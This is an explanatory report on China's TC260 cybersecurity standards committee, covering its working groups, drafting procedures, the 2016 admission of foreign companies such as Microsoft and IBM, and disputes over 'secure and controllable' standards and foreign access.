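# TC260's working groups, member organizations and foreign companies

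## How TC260 is organized and who can take part

TC260 writes China's national cybersecurity standards, including those on the security of artificial intelligence (AI). Its full name is National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, and it belongs to the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), the state body in charge of standards. These standards set out technical requirements or methods, such as how to format an encrypted message, secure an operating system or label an AI-generated picture. Chinese laws on data and networks state many duties in general terms, and TC260's documents supply much of the detail. By September 2025 the committee had published 405 national standards and had 121 more in preparation, according to SESEC's *Report on TC260 Second Standards Week* (2025). SESEC, the Seconded European Standardization Expert in China, is an office that follows standards work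 in the country for its funders, the European Commission, the European Free Trade Association and three European standards bodies.

The committee dates from 2002. Until 2024 it was called the National Information Security Standardization Technical Committee, and older documents use that name. It is the Chinese counterpart of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27, the international subcommittee for information security standards.

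Sources differ slightly on who oversees TC260. SESEC (2024) named SAC, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet. A year later, SESEC wrote that SAC administers the committee and CAC coordinates it, and left out MIIT. SAC has been part of a larger regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation, since 2018.

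CAC's influence is clearest in who chairs TC260. Wang Jingtao, a deputy head of CAC, was chairman in December 2024 and still held the post at the end of March 2026, when he addressed the plenary meeting whose agenda SESEC (2026) published. The arrangement dates back to at least January 2016, when a CAC vice minister, Wang Xiujun, chaired the first meeting of a newly constituted committee, according to *TC260 New Committee Opened To Foreign Participation* from the United States Information Technology Office (USITO), which represents American technology companies in Beijing. That committee had seven vice-chairs, all director-general-level officials, from CAC, MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security, the state centre for security evaluation, the cryptography regulator, the certification regulator and the State Secrecy Bureau. No company held any of these posts in 2016, though the individual posts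 may have changed since.

The secretariat handles TC260's daily work and sits inside the China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), a body under MIIT. The secretary-general also comes from CESI. Gao Lin, the institute's vice president, held the post in 2016, and Yang Xudong, its president, held it in 2025. Wilson (2020), speaking for an American technology trade association in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, pointed out that CESI also does technical research, helps to draft standards and certifies products against them. The same institute can therefore run the office that manages a standard, help to write it, and later check other organizations' products against it.

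### The working groups

The committee does most of its technical work in working groups, each with its own field. SESEC listed nine in September 2025, and a group for AI security has since joined them.

| Group | Field |
|---|---|
| WG1 | Cybersecurity standards system and coordination |
| WG2 | Confidentiality |
| WG3 | Cryptographic technology |
| WG4 | Identification and authorization |
| WG5 | Cybersecurity evaluation |
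| WG6 | Communication security |
| WG7 | Cybersecurity management |
| WG8 | Data security |
| SWG-ETS | Emerging technology (a special working group) |
| WG9 | AI security (began recruiting in March 2026) |

The working groups cover broad fields. WG5 handles chips, operating systems and consumer devices, while WG6 was considering a security framework for satellite internet in 2025. Some subjects fall under more than one group. In March 2026, WG8 and WG9 were both considering proposals on AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

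The table omits the Big Data Security Standards Special Working Group (SWG-BDS), which matters for the history of TC260's AI work. The group was active in April 2017, when *大数据安全标准化白皮书（2017）* (王, 陈 and colleagues, 2017) set out its plans for big data security standards. The white paper's contact address was CESI's. By December 2024 SWG-BDS was no longer among the groups that met, while WG8 and SWG-ETS were both active. The big data group may have become WG8, since their fields overlap, or its remaining business may have gone to SWG-ETS, but neither link is confirmed. SESEC gives no history for either group, and similar names do not establish a succession.

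### Three levels of participation

An organization can take part in TC260 by having a representative on the committee, joining one or more working groups, or serving as a drafting unit, which means a document lists it among its authors. These roles carry quite different powers, but reports that a company has "joined TC260" often don't specify the role.

TC260's committee seats belong to individuals. In September 2025 it had 112 members, five of whom represented foreign-funded companies. *如何申报国家级 TC 委员*, an applicants' guide from Shenzhen's market regulator (深圳市市场监督管理局), lists the general conditions for seats on national committees. A candidate must work for a legal entity established in China, have that employer's recommendation, and have spent at least five years in the field. The first requirement explains why a foreign company takes part through its Chinese subsidiary and not from headquarters.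 Candidates usually also need a senior professional title or an equivalent post. A national committee must have at least 25 members, drawn from producers, operators, users, consumers and the public interest.

National committees plan standards, organize their drafting and carry out the technical review. Votes count during the review. *Standards Setting in China* (Kamensky, 2020), a report for the US-China Business Council, describes the procedure for mandatory standards, in which reviewers look for consensus and may vote if they do not find it. The report is based on interviews with more than 30 people in companies, standards bodies and think tanks. The committee does not make the final decision, because approval comes after the review, and SAC issues most national standards.

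Working group membership is far wider, and the members are organizations. In September 2025 there were more than 800, including about 50 foreign companies such as Philips and Infineon. Members discuss proposals and drafts at meetings that TC260 holds twice a year, which have been part of a "Standards Week" since 2017. In Haikou in December 2024, seven groups went through nearly a hundred projects and proposals in three days, so they can't have spent long on each. SESEC reports that some projects moved on to the next stage there, but it mentions no vote at that meeting or at the 2025 meetings, so it is hard to tell from outside how the groups settle disagreements. In 2020, Kamensky reported that two of the groups did not accept foreign companies in practice.

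A drafting team writes the text of each standard. Its leading organization is responsible for the standard, recruits the other drafting units and directs their work. Under TC260's participation measures, available in English from SESEC (2019), only working group members may draft. Within 30 days of taking on a standard, the leading organization must call for participants on TC260's website and by other means. It then reports the list of participants and the division of work to the secretariat, with a copy to the working group, and holds a kick-off meeting. Research institutes, manufacturers, users of the standard and assessment bodies are all eligible to take part.

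After that the team has to meet at least once every two months. The leading organization sends out the text and comments at least seven days before a meeting, and participants must reply at least three days before. A participant may have as few as four days to read a draft in Chinese, consult its engineers and write an answer, which is harder for a company whose specialists work abroad. A participant that misses two meetings in a row, or changes its delegate more than three times, counts as having withdrawn.

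The measures contain no voting rule for drafting teams. Participants discuss comments at the meeting, and the leading organization records them, deals with them and keeps in touch with whoever made them. This gives the leading organization considerable discretion, but it must send minutes to the working group, so the group can see what the team discussed.

It is unclear whether TC260 still applies the 2019 measures. They have no expiry date, but SESEC's 2025 description of the committee's working methods does not mention them, and TC260 has changed its name and its groups since 2019. The measures are good evidence of how drafting worked, or was supposed to work, in 2019, but only a guide to how later standards were drafted.

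### From proposal to publication

The official stages are the same for every national standard. The market regulator's rules on national standards, 国家市场监督管理总局's *国家标准管理办法* (2022), took effect in March 2023 and list the stages as proposal, project approval, drafting, public comment, technical review, notification abroad, numbering, and approval with publication. The later stages can be traced for a TC260 standard on personal information protection audits, which check whether an organization handles personal data as the law requires.

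According to Kamensky, government departments, companies, other organizations and private citizens can all propose a mandatory standard. In TC260, proposals go before a working group, where they sometimes compete. WG8's agenda for March 2026 listed fourteen proposals, including two with the same title, on labelling network data, from different proposers. SAC lists the projects it accepts in a public drafting plan, and the leading organization for each project then starts to gather its team.

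Once the drafting team has a text ready, TC260 opens it for public comment for 60 days, a period that SESEC describes as required for draft standards. This seems to be an improvement. In early 2020 the market regulator had just lengthened the period from 30 to 60 days, but only for mandatory standards, and companies told Kamensky that it was often far shorter for other standards. The audit standard, meant to help apply the audit duties in China's Personal Information Protection Law, was open for comment from July to September 2024. That December, WG8 moved it forward in Haikou along with other projects.

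Working group members can discuss draft standards before the public consultation. In March 2026, WG8 discussed a "draft for comments" of a standard on how organizations share data or process it for one another. SESEC's *National Standards Projects under TC260 as of Apr 2026* (2026) still lists that project as "under drafting", not "under public comment". Members had apparently read the draft before it was open to everyone else, when changes are easier to make.

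An exchange in WG5 in September 2025 shows how drafters may respond to an objection. A Siemens representative argued that a draft on embedded operating systems, the software inside devices such as industrial controllers, was stricter than the mandatory standard for critical network equipment and required more than low-powered devices could manage. The drafting team replied that a recommended standard should require more than the mandatory baseline, but it also asked Siemens to name the clauses that caused trouble and promised to study them. SESEC, whose staff observed the meeting, presents this as a healthy exchange. It was, but the drafters still decided what to change.

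The 2019 measures add a trial after the comment period, in which the leading organization has the participants test whether the standard works in practice and reports the results to the secretariat. Technical review, approval and numbering follow. The audit standard came out as GB/T 46903-2025, so it was published at most about a year after the Haikou meeting. After publication, at least the mandatory standards come up for re-examination every five years or sooner. By March 2026, WG8 was discussing a companion standard on the firms that carry out such audits.

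### Standards, practice guides and technical reports

The letters in a standard's number show its legal force. GB, from *guobiao* ("national standard"), marks a mandatory standard. The market regulator's rules reserve mandatory standards for health, the safety of life and property, national security, ecological safety and the basic needs of economic and social management. GB/T marks a recommended standard, which is formally voluntary. TC260 writes mostly recommended standards, but SESEC's *SACTC260 Standards List* (2026) includes both kinds. GB 46864-2025 sets requirements for wiping data from electronic products, and GB/T 47020-2026 defines a data format for software bills of materials, which list the components in a program.

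In practice, a recommended standard (GB/T) becomes binding once a regulation, contract or government tender requires it. Some companies also told Kamensky that they had received fines for not meeting voluntary standards and had contested them with varying success. For a company that sells in China, helping to draft a GB/T can therefore matter as much as helping to draft a mandatory standard (GB).

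TC260's secretariat also issues practice guides, which deal with cybersecurity laws, policies, standards and topical issues. They are meant to spread knowledge and help organizations apply the rules. The guides have no GB number and are not national standards, so they do not go through the process that ends with SAC's approval. TC260 adopted rules for drafting and managing the guides on 21 October 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted TC260 cybersecurity standards practice guidelines*, an entry in a database of digital regulation.

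The secretariat also publishes technical research reports, which set no requirements but suggest which standards TC260 should write next. It released five at the Standards Week of March 2026, on AI agents, smart driving, AI-driven machines such as industrial robots, satellite networks, and 6G, the next generation of mobile networks. When WG6 discussed the 6G project in September 2025, experts warned that 6G was too young for work on particular technical routes such as "endogenous security", or protection built into the network itself, and "boundary security". They recommended a broader study that would concentrate on a framework. *网络安全标准化技术研究报告* (邱, 袁 and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for future standards, but it keeps both disputed terms in its title and is built around them. It credits three state research and security bodies, the equipment maker ZTE and units of China Mobile with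 technical support.

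## The admission of foreign companies in 2016

Foreign companies received their first full seats on TC260 in January 2016, when a second committee of 81 members replaced the original committee of 48. The new committee first met in Beijing on 14 January. USITO, drawing on a report from SAC's website, wrote that companies had gained a larger presence and that four of them were foreign, but did not name the four.

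Two ministers spoke at the meeting: Lu Wei, then head of CAC, and Zhi Shuping, head of the state quality inspection agency. Zhi told the committee to plan standards to go with China's cybersecurity laws and to speed up work on subjects such as critical infrastructure, security reviews and privacy. He also told the committee, which foreign companies had joined, to win wider use abroad for Chinese standards and for technology based on Chinese-owned intellectual property.

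European companies also wanted seats. Six days after the meeting, representatives of the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China visited the secretariat to ask about access, according to the European Chamber's *Meeting with National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee (TC260)* (2016). They met Liu Xiangang, the deputy secretary-general, and two senior engineers. The two sides discussed what had happened "in the past several months" on opening the committee to foreign companies, which puts the start of that process in 2015. They agreed to cooperate more closely, but the chamber's notice mentions no offer of a seat.

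### Which companies got in

On August 25, 2016, the Wall Street Journal reported that TC260 had admitted Microsoft, Cisco, Intel and IBM earlier that year. CircleID's *China Taking Steps to Show it is Responsive to Foreign Concerns* (2016) quotes the report's main passage, in which unnamed people familiar with the discussions said the companies could now take an active part in drafting rules. Until then, foreign companies could only observe.

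These are almost certainly the four companies that USITO had counted in January, because both accounts describe four foreign companies gaining a new status for the first time in early 2016. Telecompaper's *China cybersecurity body welcomes foreign tech companies* (2016), a summary of the Journal's report, also mentions the same increase from 48 members to 81.

Of the four companies, only Microsoft and Cisco confirmed at the time that they were members. The Journal could not immediately reach Intel and IBM, and SC Magazine's *China allows foreign tech firms to participate in creating cybersecurity standards* reports that neither replied to the magazine either. The 2016 evidence for their membership therefore comes from anonymous sources, but both companies held seats in 2025, which makes the original report easier to believe.

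A committee seat does not guarantee a place on a drafting team, but it was still valuable. Wilson told the US-China commission in 2020 that foreign companies in some other Chinese technical committees could not reach the levels where decisions and approvals happen.

### "Secure and controllable"

The companies joined during a long dispute over the phrase "secure and controllable". Chinese regulators used it for technology that the state could trust, but it was unclear what a product had to do to qualify. People familiar with TC260 told the Journal that the committee was responsible for defining which technologies met the description, which helps to explain why the companies' admission made international news.

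Whether foreign products could qualify as "secure and controllable" depended largely on how the term was defined. Adam Segal, who ran the digital policy programme at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told SC Magazine that it had generally referred to Chinese intellectual property. Under that definition, a foreign product would struggle to qualify however secure it was. If the term instead meant that a product had passed a security test, foreign and Chinese products could both qualify.

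The phrase "secure and controllable" became a trade issue in December 2014, when China's banking regulator published draft rules on the technology that banks could buy. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the rules set minimum quotas for products that the authorities had certified as meeting that description. Suppliers without the certificate would have had to compete for the remaining purchases. Banks would also have had to prove that their equipment qualified, through what Telecompaper called intrusive testing and information disclosure.

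The regulator suspended the rules in 2015 and then revived them. Reuters' *China summons Western tech firms, revives bank cyber rules* (2015) reports that its officials told several Western technology companies that August that they would seek opinions on a new version over the next month. Microsoft, IBM and Cisco attended the meeting, five months before TC260's new committee first met. President Xi Jinping was due to make his first visit to Washington as president a few weeks later. In October the insurance regulator published draft rules similar to the banking ones.

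Beijing made some concessions. The counterterrorism law that China's legislature passed in December 2015 still required companies to give the authorities technical assistance, but it dropped an earlier clause that would have made them decrypt information. By August 2016 the government had also suspended the "secure and controllable" requirements for the financial sector, according to Telecompaper, though the insurance rules were still pending.

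Similar language then appeared in the second draft of the Cybersecurity Law, which China released for comment in July 2016. The draft required governments at provincial level and above to support "secure and reliable" network products and services. The law firm Covington (2016) noted that the term resembled "secure and controllable" and that the draft did not explain it. The new wording did little to reassure foreign suppliers, since it was just as vague and the law would apply far beyond banks and insurers.

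The Paypers, a payments news site, described the period as nearly two years of conflict between Beijing, Western governments and foreign business groups, which is consistent with the 20 months between the banking rules and the Journal's article. According to the National Law Review, the 2026 Special 301 report, the US government's annual review of intellectual property protection abroad, still lists "secure and controllable" policies among American concerns. The report lists China's standards-setting processes as a separate concern.

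### The trade associations' letter

On 10 August 2016, two weeks before the Journal's article, 46 business associations wrote to Li Keqiang, China's premier. The letter was the largest joint action of its kind since at least 2010, according to the Associated Press report *Business groups appeal to China over cybersecurity law* (McDonald, 2016).

The signatories included the American chambers of commerce in China, Japan and Korea, the US Chamber of Commerce, BusinessEurope and Keidanren, the Japanese business federation. Technology associations such as the Semiconductor Industry Association also signed, as did groups from Australia, Canada and Mexico. Eleven of the 46 signatories represented insurers or insurance brokers, which had a direct interest because the letter dealt with the pending insurance rules as well as the draft Cybersecurity Law.

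The associations' letter, available as the US-China Business Council's *Letter to Premier Li* (2016), raises three objections. The associations said broad requirements to keep data in China would hold back growth without making anyone safer. They said security reviews and product requirements might weaken security and count as technical barriers to trade under World Trade Organization rules. They also said duties to retain data, share it and assist law enforcement would expose systems and personal information to malicious actors.

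The associations asked Li to have both measures revised to follow international policy models. They appealed to his government's aims, citing the G20 summit China was about to host and Xi's stated goal of opening up and cooperating in cyberspace. In the letter, they did not mention TC260 or ask for seats on any standards committee.

The August 2016 letter cannot have led to the admission of the four companies either, because it came almost seven months after the new committee's first meeting. The two events are easy to link because news of the seats broke two weeks after the letter. The earlier dispute over bank technology may have influenced the decision.

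China's Foreign Ministry answered the associations within a week, saying that the law would not create obstacles for foreign business and that their concern was unnecessary, as Toh (2016) reported in *China Says Foreign Investors’ Concern Over Its Cybersecurity Bill Is ‘Unnecessary’*. The associations did not get the changes they sought in the law, although foreign companies gained seats in 2016 on the committee that wrote the standards under it. In November, after China had adopted the law, the associations wrote again. In this second letter, published by BusinessEurope (2016), they thanked the government for acknowledging their concerns but said that the final text had left serious ones unaddressed.

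### Why TC260 opened its committee

Chinese officials said little in public about why they had admitted the companies. The closest thing to an official rationale came from a symposium that TC260 held on 7 May 2016 to study a recent speech by Xi, attended by CAC and SAC officials. According to USITO's *TC260 Sets Focus Based on President Xi's Recent Cybersecurity Meeting*, committee members described standards as a core part of national competition in cyberspace. They also said that standards work had to take account of both openness and indigenous innovation, and wanted to vigorously promote Chinese standards as international ones.

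CAC returned to the last of these aims in new guidelines on 22 August, three days before the Journal's article. Like earlier guidelines, they called for stricter cybersecurity controls, but they put more weight on common standards within China and on influence over global rules. Foreign members could help with that influence, since other countries may accept a standard more readily if companies known abroad helped develop it. This is an inference from the stated aims, which neither the symposium nor the guidelines, as reported, linked to the four seats.

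The Journal presented the move as an attempt to ease foreign concerns, and the outside analysts were cautiously positive. Bruce McConnell, vice president of the EastWest Institute, an international security think tank, saw signs that China was adjusting to the market and recognized how international the technology supply chain was. The institute's *Bruce McConnell Discusses China's Cyber Control* (2016) reproduces that comment from the Journal. McConnell told SC Magazine that the companies' early involvement was promising but that it was too soon to call it a major shift. He added that relations on cybersecurity had improved somewhat since China and the United States signed an agreement on it in September 2015.

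Segal put more weight on China's own commercial interests. He thought Beijing feared that using cybersecurity standards to keep Western companies out would make Chinese companies less competitive in the long run. He said companies were finding it harder to satisfy several national security agendas at once, and that the result was competing standards. Chinese companies that sell abroad face the same problem with foreign governments' security requirements.

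The timing somewhat supports the idea that Beijing wanted to calm the dispute. The European Chamber's notice shows that the opening was under way by late 2015, around the time of the renewed argument over bank technology, Xi's visit to Washington and the cybersecurity agreement. But this evidence is circumstantial and equally compatible with Segal's explanation. Officials may well have had both motives.

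### Foreign members since 2016

The 2016 expansion added 33 seats to the committee, bringing the total to 81, and admitted four foreign companies. Over the next nine years the committee grew by another 31 seats, to 112, but the number of foreign companies rose by only one, so their share fell from 4.9% to 4.5%. The five foreign-funded companies with seats in September 2025 were Intel, IBM, Amazon, Siemens and Schneider, according to SESEC.

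The makeup of the foreign membership changed more than its size. All four of the original foreign members were American, while the 2025 list includes Siemens from Germany and Schneider from France. European companies therefore got the access that their chamber had asked about in 2016, though the year they got it is unclear.

| Company | Committee seat in 2016 | Committee seat in September 2025 | Named as a WG9 member in April 2026 |
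|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes, confirmed | No | Yes |
| Cisco | Yes, confirmed | No | No |
| Intel | Yes, from unnamed sources | Yes | No |
| IBM | Yes, from unnamed sources | Yes | No |
| Amazon | No | Yes | Yes |
| Siemens | No | Yes | Yes |
| Schneider | No | Yes | No |

Microsoft and Cisco, the two companies that had confirmed their membership in 2016, were no longer on the committee in 2025. SESEC lists five names for the five foreign representatives, and neither company is among them. It is not known when in those nine years they left, or why. They may have lost their seats in a round of new appointments, which the committee must have had at least once to reach 112 members. Seats also belong to individuals, so a company could lose its place when its representative retires or changes jobs. There is no direct evidence for either explanation, or for the idea that TC260 forced the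 two companies out.

Microsoft, at least, still takes part in TC260's work. SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) names its Chinese subsidiary as a member of WG9, the new AI security group, along with those of Amazon Web Services, Dell, Siemens and Fujifilm. These are only examples of WG9's foreign-invested members, so Intel, IBM or Cisco may also belong. The five made up 5.6% of the group's 89 member organizations in April 2026, and the real foreign share may be higher. Across all the working groups, the foreign share was about 6% in September 2025, slightly more than on the committee.

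SESEC sees the foreign membership of WG9 as a sign of growing international engagement. The evidence for growth is weak because WG9 is new and has no earlier membership to compare with. Amazon and Siemens already had committee seats, and Microsoft had held one a decade earlier.

SESEC reported no new committee at the spring 2026 Standards Week, so its September 2025 count is the latest available. TC260 also set up a study group on international cybersecurity standardization there, alongside WG9. The group is led by Lin Ning, a senior expert at CESI. It follows standards work abroad, compares it with China's and helps put forward Chinese proposals for international standards, an aim Zhi set for the committee in January 2016.

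## The dispute over how open the process is

In 2016, within a year of joining TC260, Microsoft, Intel and IBM objected in writing to its draft standards for judging how "secure and controllable" an IT product was. That November TC260 published a log of the comments with its responses, which makes it possible to compare what the companies asked for with what they got. The Wall Street Journal reported on the log in *Microsoft, Intel, IBM push back on China* (2016).

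### The 2016 comment log

According to the Journal, suppliers would have had to provide their source code and design details so that the authorities could check them for flaws and "back doors", or hidden ways into a system. Evaluators would also have graded how a product handled data and how well its supply chain could withstand economic and political change. Chinese officials defended such measures as protection against foreign spying. They often cited claims by Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor, that American products sold abroad routinely contained back doors.

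The source code demand was in TC260's draft standards, so the companies took their objections to the committee. Some coverage, including *Tech Giants Push Back Against China's New Cyber Security Bill* (Parmar, 2016), instead attributed the demand to the Cybersecurity Law that China had just adopted.

| Who commented | Comment | TC260's response |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Letting visitors view code at its Beijing centre should be enough | "Not accepted"; wording unchanged |
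| Intel | Disclosing chip details would hurt innovation and make products less secure | Not reported |
| Microsoft and Intel | Questioned a higher ranking for products that "politics" cannot disrupt | "Partially accepted"; political factors stayed in the next draft |
| IBM | Purely commercial cloud facilities should not have to be in China | Many sectors affect social stability and the public interest |
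| Guo Qiquan, Ministry of Public Security | The trend is towards domestic production | "Approved" |

Microsoft argued that handing over source code proves only that the code exists. It was willing to let officials see its code, but at its own "Transparency Center" in Beijing. The Washington Times (2016) reported that IBM had said in 2015 that it let the Chinese government review some of its code in a controlled setting. The dispute was therefore partly about who would control the code during an inspection.

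An American supplier can't meet the political criterion by fixing its product, because it can't stop the US government from restricting exports. When Intel asked for clarification, TC260 said it had partially accepted the point. The criterion remained in the next draft, though, so TC260 may have changed only the wording.

IBM wanted commercial and government computing to be treated separately. TC260's staff rejected the distinction, replying that the question was not purely commercial. Data Center Dynamics' *US tech companies try to fight China's new cyber security rules* notes that, because of existing laws, IBM and Microsoft already ran their Chinese cloud services from the data centres of 21Vianet, a local company.

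Guo's comment most undermined the official claim of equal treatment. He was chief engineer of the police ministry's network security bureau, and his ministry held one of the committee's vice-chairs. "The big trend is called shifting to domestic production," he wrote. He added that the standards could not be worded that way, so people used "independent and controllable" instead. The same month, a spokesman for the internet regulator had said that foreigners who expected the Cybersecurity Law to favour Chinese companies had misunderstood it.

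The Journal does not report what text, if any, TC260 changed after approving Guo's suggestion, or how it ruled on comments from dozens of Chinese companies, agencies and experts. If TC260 also refused most of their requests, the log would be evidence that it rarely changed its drafts, rather than that it was biased against foreigners. Membership gave companies no veto, since Microsoft had a confirmed seat and still lost on source code. Foreign companies also had little leverage outside the committee. James Gong, a lawyer at Herbert Smith Freehills, told the Journal they were unlikely to leave so large a market over the rules.

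### What the final standards say

European companies raised the same problems a month later. On 20 December the European Chamber sent TC260 comments on the draft standards for processors, operating systems and office software, which its *Submission of Comments to TC260 on Secure & Controllable Standards* (2016) summarizes. The chamber asked the committee to remove the source code requirements and the duty to keep data in China, and to clarify the rules on cryptography. It also asked whether TC260 planned standards for more products, and whether state-owned enterprises and operators of critical infrastructure would in practice have to follow the new standards.

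The final series, GB/T 36630, came out in September 2018 and took effect in April 2019. It did cover another product, general-purpose computers, in *GB/T 36630.5-2018* (2018). The Chinese title of the series still contains the phrase for "secure and controllable".

The first part, the Standardization Administration of China's *GB/T 36630.1-2018* (2018), defines the phrase through users' rights to control their own data, control the products they own and freely choose which products they use. A supplier violates the last right if it exploits a customer's dependence, for example by forcing an update or maliciously cutting off supply. Evaluators must apply non-discriminatory criteria, score similar products by the same rules and respect the supplier's intellectual property.

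None of these rights depends on a supplier's nationality. On paper, the definition is closer to the security test that foreign companies could hope to pass than to the preference for Chinese intellectual property that Segal described in 2016. But the scoring could put foreign suppliers at a disadvantage. Evaluators consider whether a supplier can keep delivering, how far its core components are themselves "controllable", and how stable its supply chain is. An American chipmaker could lose points for its exposure to US export controls even if its chips were secure.

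The standard also allows some criteria to be "priority" items. A product that fails one of these scores zero, and the evaluation ends. The standard gives the example of a processor that a court has found to infringe intellectual property and whose maker has not dealt with the matter properly.

It is less clear what happened to the source code requirement, because Part 1 leaves the detailed criteria for each product to the other parts. Sacks (2019), then a fellow at the think tank New America, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in *China Challenges to U.S. Commerce* that suppliers of processors, operating systems and office software had to submit source code and design documents for assessment. If she was right, the companies and the European Chamber failed to get the requirement removed. But she drew on a study from August 2018, a month before the final standards appeared, so she may have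 been describing the drafts. She also warned that testing could expose source code even where no rule explicitly required companies to disclose it, so removing the requirement might not have prevented exposure.

The chamber asked whether the standards would become compulsory. Like other GB/T standards, they are voluntary until a buyer or regulation requires them. Sacks said that some private customers, as well as state ones, refused to buy products without a related certificate.

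China formally tells foreign governments less in advance about recommended standards than about mandatory ones, which it has to disclose to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2017 it turned 1,077 mandatory standards into recommended ones. Sacks argued that China used vague language in its standards partly to avoid challenges at the WTO. Kamensky described the wider reform more favourably, as an effort to streamline mandatory standards, but also noted that businesses struggle to spot voluntary standards that are compulsory in practice.

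### Access to the working groups

In early 2020, two working groups were closed to foreign companies. A third, the cryptography group WG3, had admitted them only "very recently", according to Kamensky. No written policy kept foreign companies out, but their applications never received a decision, so they had no refusal to challenge.

Kamensky did not name the two closed groups, but WG2, which handles confidentiality, is a likely candidate. Kamensky accepted that national security can justify excluding foreigners from work on classified systems, but objected to extending that justification to ordinary commercial matters. In one case outside TC260, officials cited national security when they withheld information about a policy on petrol containing ethanol from much of the industry, including foreign companies.

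It is uncertain whether the two groups have opened since. SESEC did not say in September 2025 which groups the foreign members belonged to. Seven of TC260's nine groups met in Kunming that month. The other two may be the closed ones, but they could have been absent for a more ordinary reason.

The opening of WG3 mattered because its standards apply to much more than specialist encryption products. SESEC says the aim is to make Chinese commercial cryptography a compulsory part of all information systems, and expects this to create significant barriers for products entering critical sectors. A foreign supplier may therefore need to redesign a product that already meets international standards.

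Companies admitted to a working group cannot necessarily vote in it. Kamensky advised companies to persuade undecided participants to vote with them, but that advice was about technical committees. Whether foreign members can vote in every TC260 working group is unconfirmed.

Even so, access has improved a great deal since the 2000s. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI 2008) reported that SAC had allowed foreign enterprises to send observers to technical committees. ANSI took this to mean that they could only observe, because Chinese documents of this kind generally forbid whatever they do not expressly permit. Committee leaders disagreed about who counted as foreign, and some included joint ventures and even the Chinese-registered subsidiaries through which foreign companies now take part.

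### Late notice and control of the agenda

Many of the remaining complaints are about timing. Companies told Kamensky that Chinese technical committees rarely sent out agendas and proposals early enough for a multinational to prepare. The early stages of drafting were often open only to invited experts. Government bodies also kept tight control over which standards the committees wrote, so a company could help improve a draft without having a say in whether China needed the standard.

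Wilson added that even where foreign companies had access, China drafted and approved standards too fast for substantive discussion. The standards often followed specifications that Chinese companies already used, which gave those companies a head start. The public comment period comes after the drafters have made their main choices, though Kamensky found that late comments could still work if much of an industry objected.

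Companies also complained that they never learned whether anyone had considered their comments. This is one complaint TC260 can answer fairly well. Its 2016 log included responses, even if unwelcome ones, and the drafters of the embedded systems standard replied to Siemens in person in 2025. These two cases do not prove that TC260 always replies, but both went further than what Kamensky said Chinese committees generally do.

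In the most serious procedural complaint, several companies told Kamensky that Chinese participants met without them outside the committees, often on national security grounds, and that committees sometimes just approved what had already been decided there. If this happens in TC260, foreign companies could attend every official meeting and still be absent when decisions are made. But the companies were speaking about Chinese committees in general, and Kamensky does not link the practice to TC260.

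Foreign companies seem to do better when Chinese companies or officials want the same thing. In 2019 Sacks said that China had still not settled its rules on sending data abroad, largely because Chinese companies with international ambitions had resisted them. American companies opposed the restrictions too, so they benefited from the delay. They may have had fewer allies on source code because, as Sacks noted, Chinese companies might worry less about giving sensitive information to their own government. This could help explain why Microsoft's objection failed, though no source makes that connection.

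### The case for TC260's openness

TC260 describes its methods as open and based on broad participation. It has a public comment period and holds meetings twice a year, and SESEC reported in September 2025 that it makes all its national standards free to read online. More than 30 experts from the international subcommittees attended the Kunming meetings, alongside over 900 Chinese participants.

Kamensky's report comes from an American business group but supports part of this defence. Kamensky found that committees managed by SAC, as TC260 is, tended to be more transparent and to follow procedure better than others, and put this down to SAC's experience in international standards bodies. SAC also runs public databases that show how far a national standard has got and who drafted it.

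Chinese officials have also defended the purpose of the rules. Zhao Zeliang, who headed CAC's cybersecurity bureau, said in 2016 that the Cybersecurity Law was compatible with international trade rules and that China was not using its security requirements as a trade barrier.

TC260 can also point to the more than 60 international standards it has adopted, which make up over 15% of the standards it has published. Across China as a whole, just over a third of the national standards in force in January 2020 drew fully or partly on international ones. The comparison is rough because the dates and subjects differ, but TC260's work seems more distinctively Chinese than average.

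The Foreign Investment Law, in force since January 2020, gives foreign companies a legal argument for better access because it commits the state to letting foreign-invested enterprises take part in standards work on equal terms with domestic companies. This commitment is most useful for challenging an explicit ban and less useful to a company whose application is never answered.

In 2019, just before the law took effect, the US-China Business Council surveyed its American member companies about their treatment in standards setting. About a third (34%) reported equal or favourable treatment, 43% said their treatment was slightly below equal, and 23% called it unfavourable. In addition, 30% said they had experienced protectionism related to standards. The survey covered many industries, so it is only indirect evidence about TC260, and it cannot show whether the law has worked.

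The US government remains critical. The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) said in 2025 that Chinese officials had in some cases pressed foreign companies that wanted to join standards work to license their technology on unfavourable terms, and that talks on standards had brought "minimal progress" (National Law Review, *United States Trade Representative 2025 National Trade Estimate Report*, 2025). USTR based the licensing accusation on what companies had told it over the years and did not name TC260.

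In March 2026, USTR's *2025 Report to Congress on China's WTO Compliance* (2026) listed encryption as a trade concern, alongside the standards and "secure and controllable" policies that also appear in that year's Special 301 report. Weeks later, according to The Hawk's *US report casts China as systemic rival, not just trade challenge* (2026), USTR wrote that Beijing was continuing its plans to replace foreign technology with domestic alternatives. Guo described essentially the same trend in 2016.

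### The limits of counting seats

SAC's main statistical evidence for openness is the number of committees with foreign members. A widely quoted figure of 821 committees, or 61.4% of the total, dates from the end of 2023. SESEC's *Participation Statistics of Foreign Invested Enterprises in China's National Standardization Committees* (2025) gives newer, lower figures.

| National technical committees | End of 2023 | End of June 2025 |
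|---|---|---|
| Committees with foreign-enterprise members | 821 | 791 |
| Share of all committees | 61.4% | 58% |
| Seats held by foreign enterprises | 3,517 | 3,333 |
| Share of all seats | 6.0% | 5.4% |

Foreign enterprises lost 184 seats in those eighteen months, while the total number of seats grew by roughly 3,000. SAC nevertheless said in July 2025 that foreign participation had become broader and deeper under China's national plan for standardization. That could still be true over a longer period, or of the work that foreign members do.

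The share of committees with foreign members is much larger than the foreign share of seats because a committee needs only one foreign member to count. Committees with any foreign members had about four on average in mid-2025. TC260 had five, but it is a large committee, so foreign members held 4.5% of its seats, below the national average of 5.4%.

Neither measure shows how much influence the members have. In 2016 Microsoft counted as a foreign member while TC260 was rejecting its position on source code. A count of committee seats also misses companies that take part only in working groups. A low foreign share does not prove that foreign companies are excluded, since some may decide that taking part is not worthwhile.

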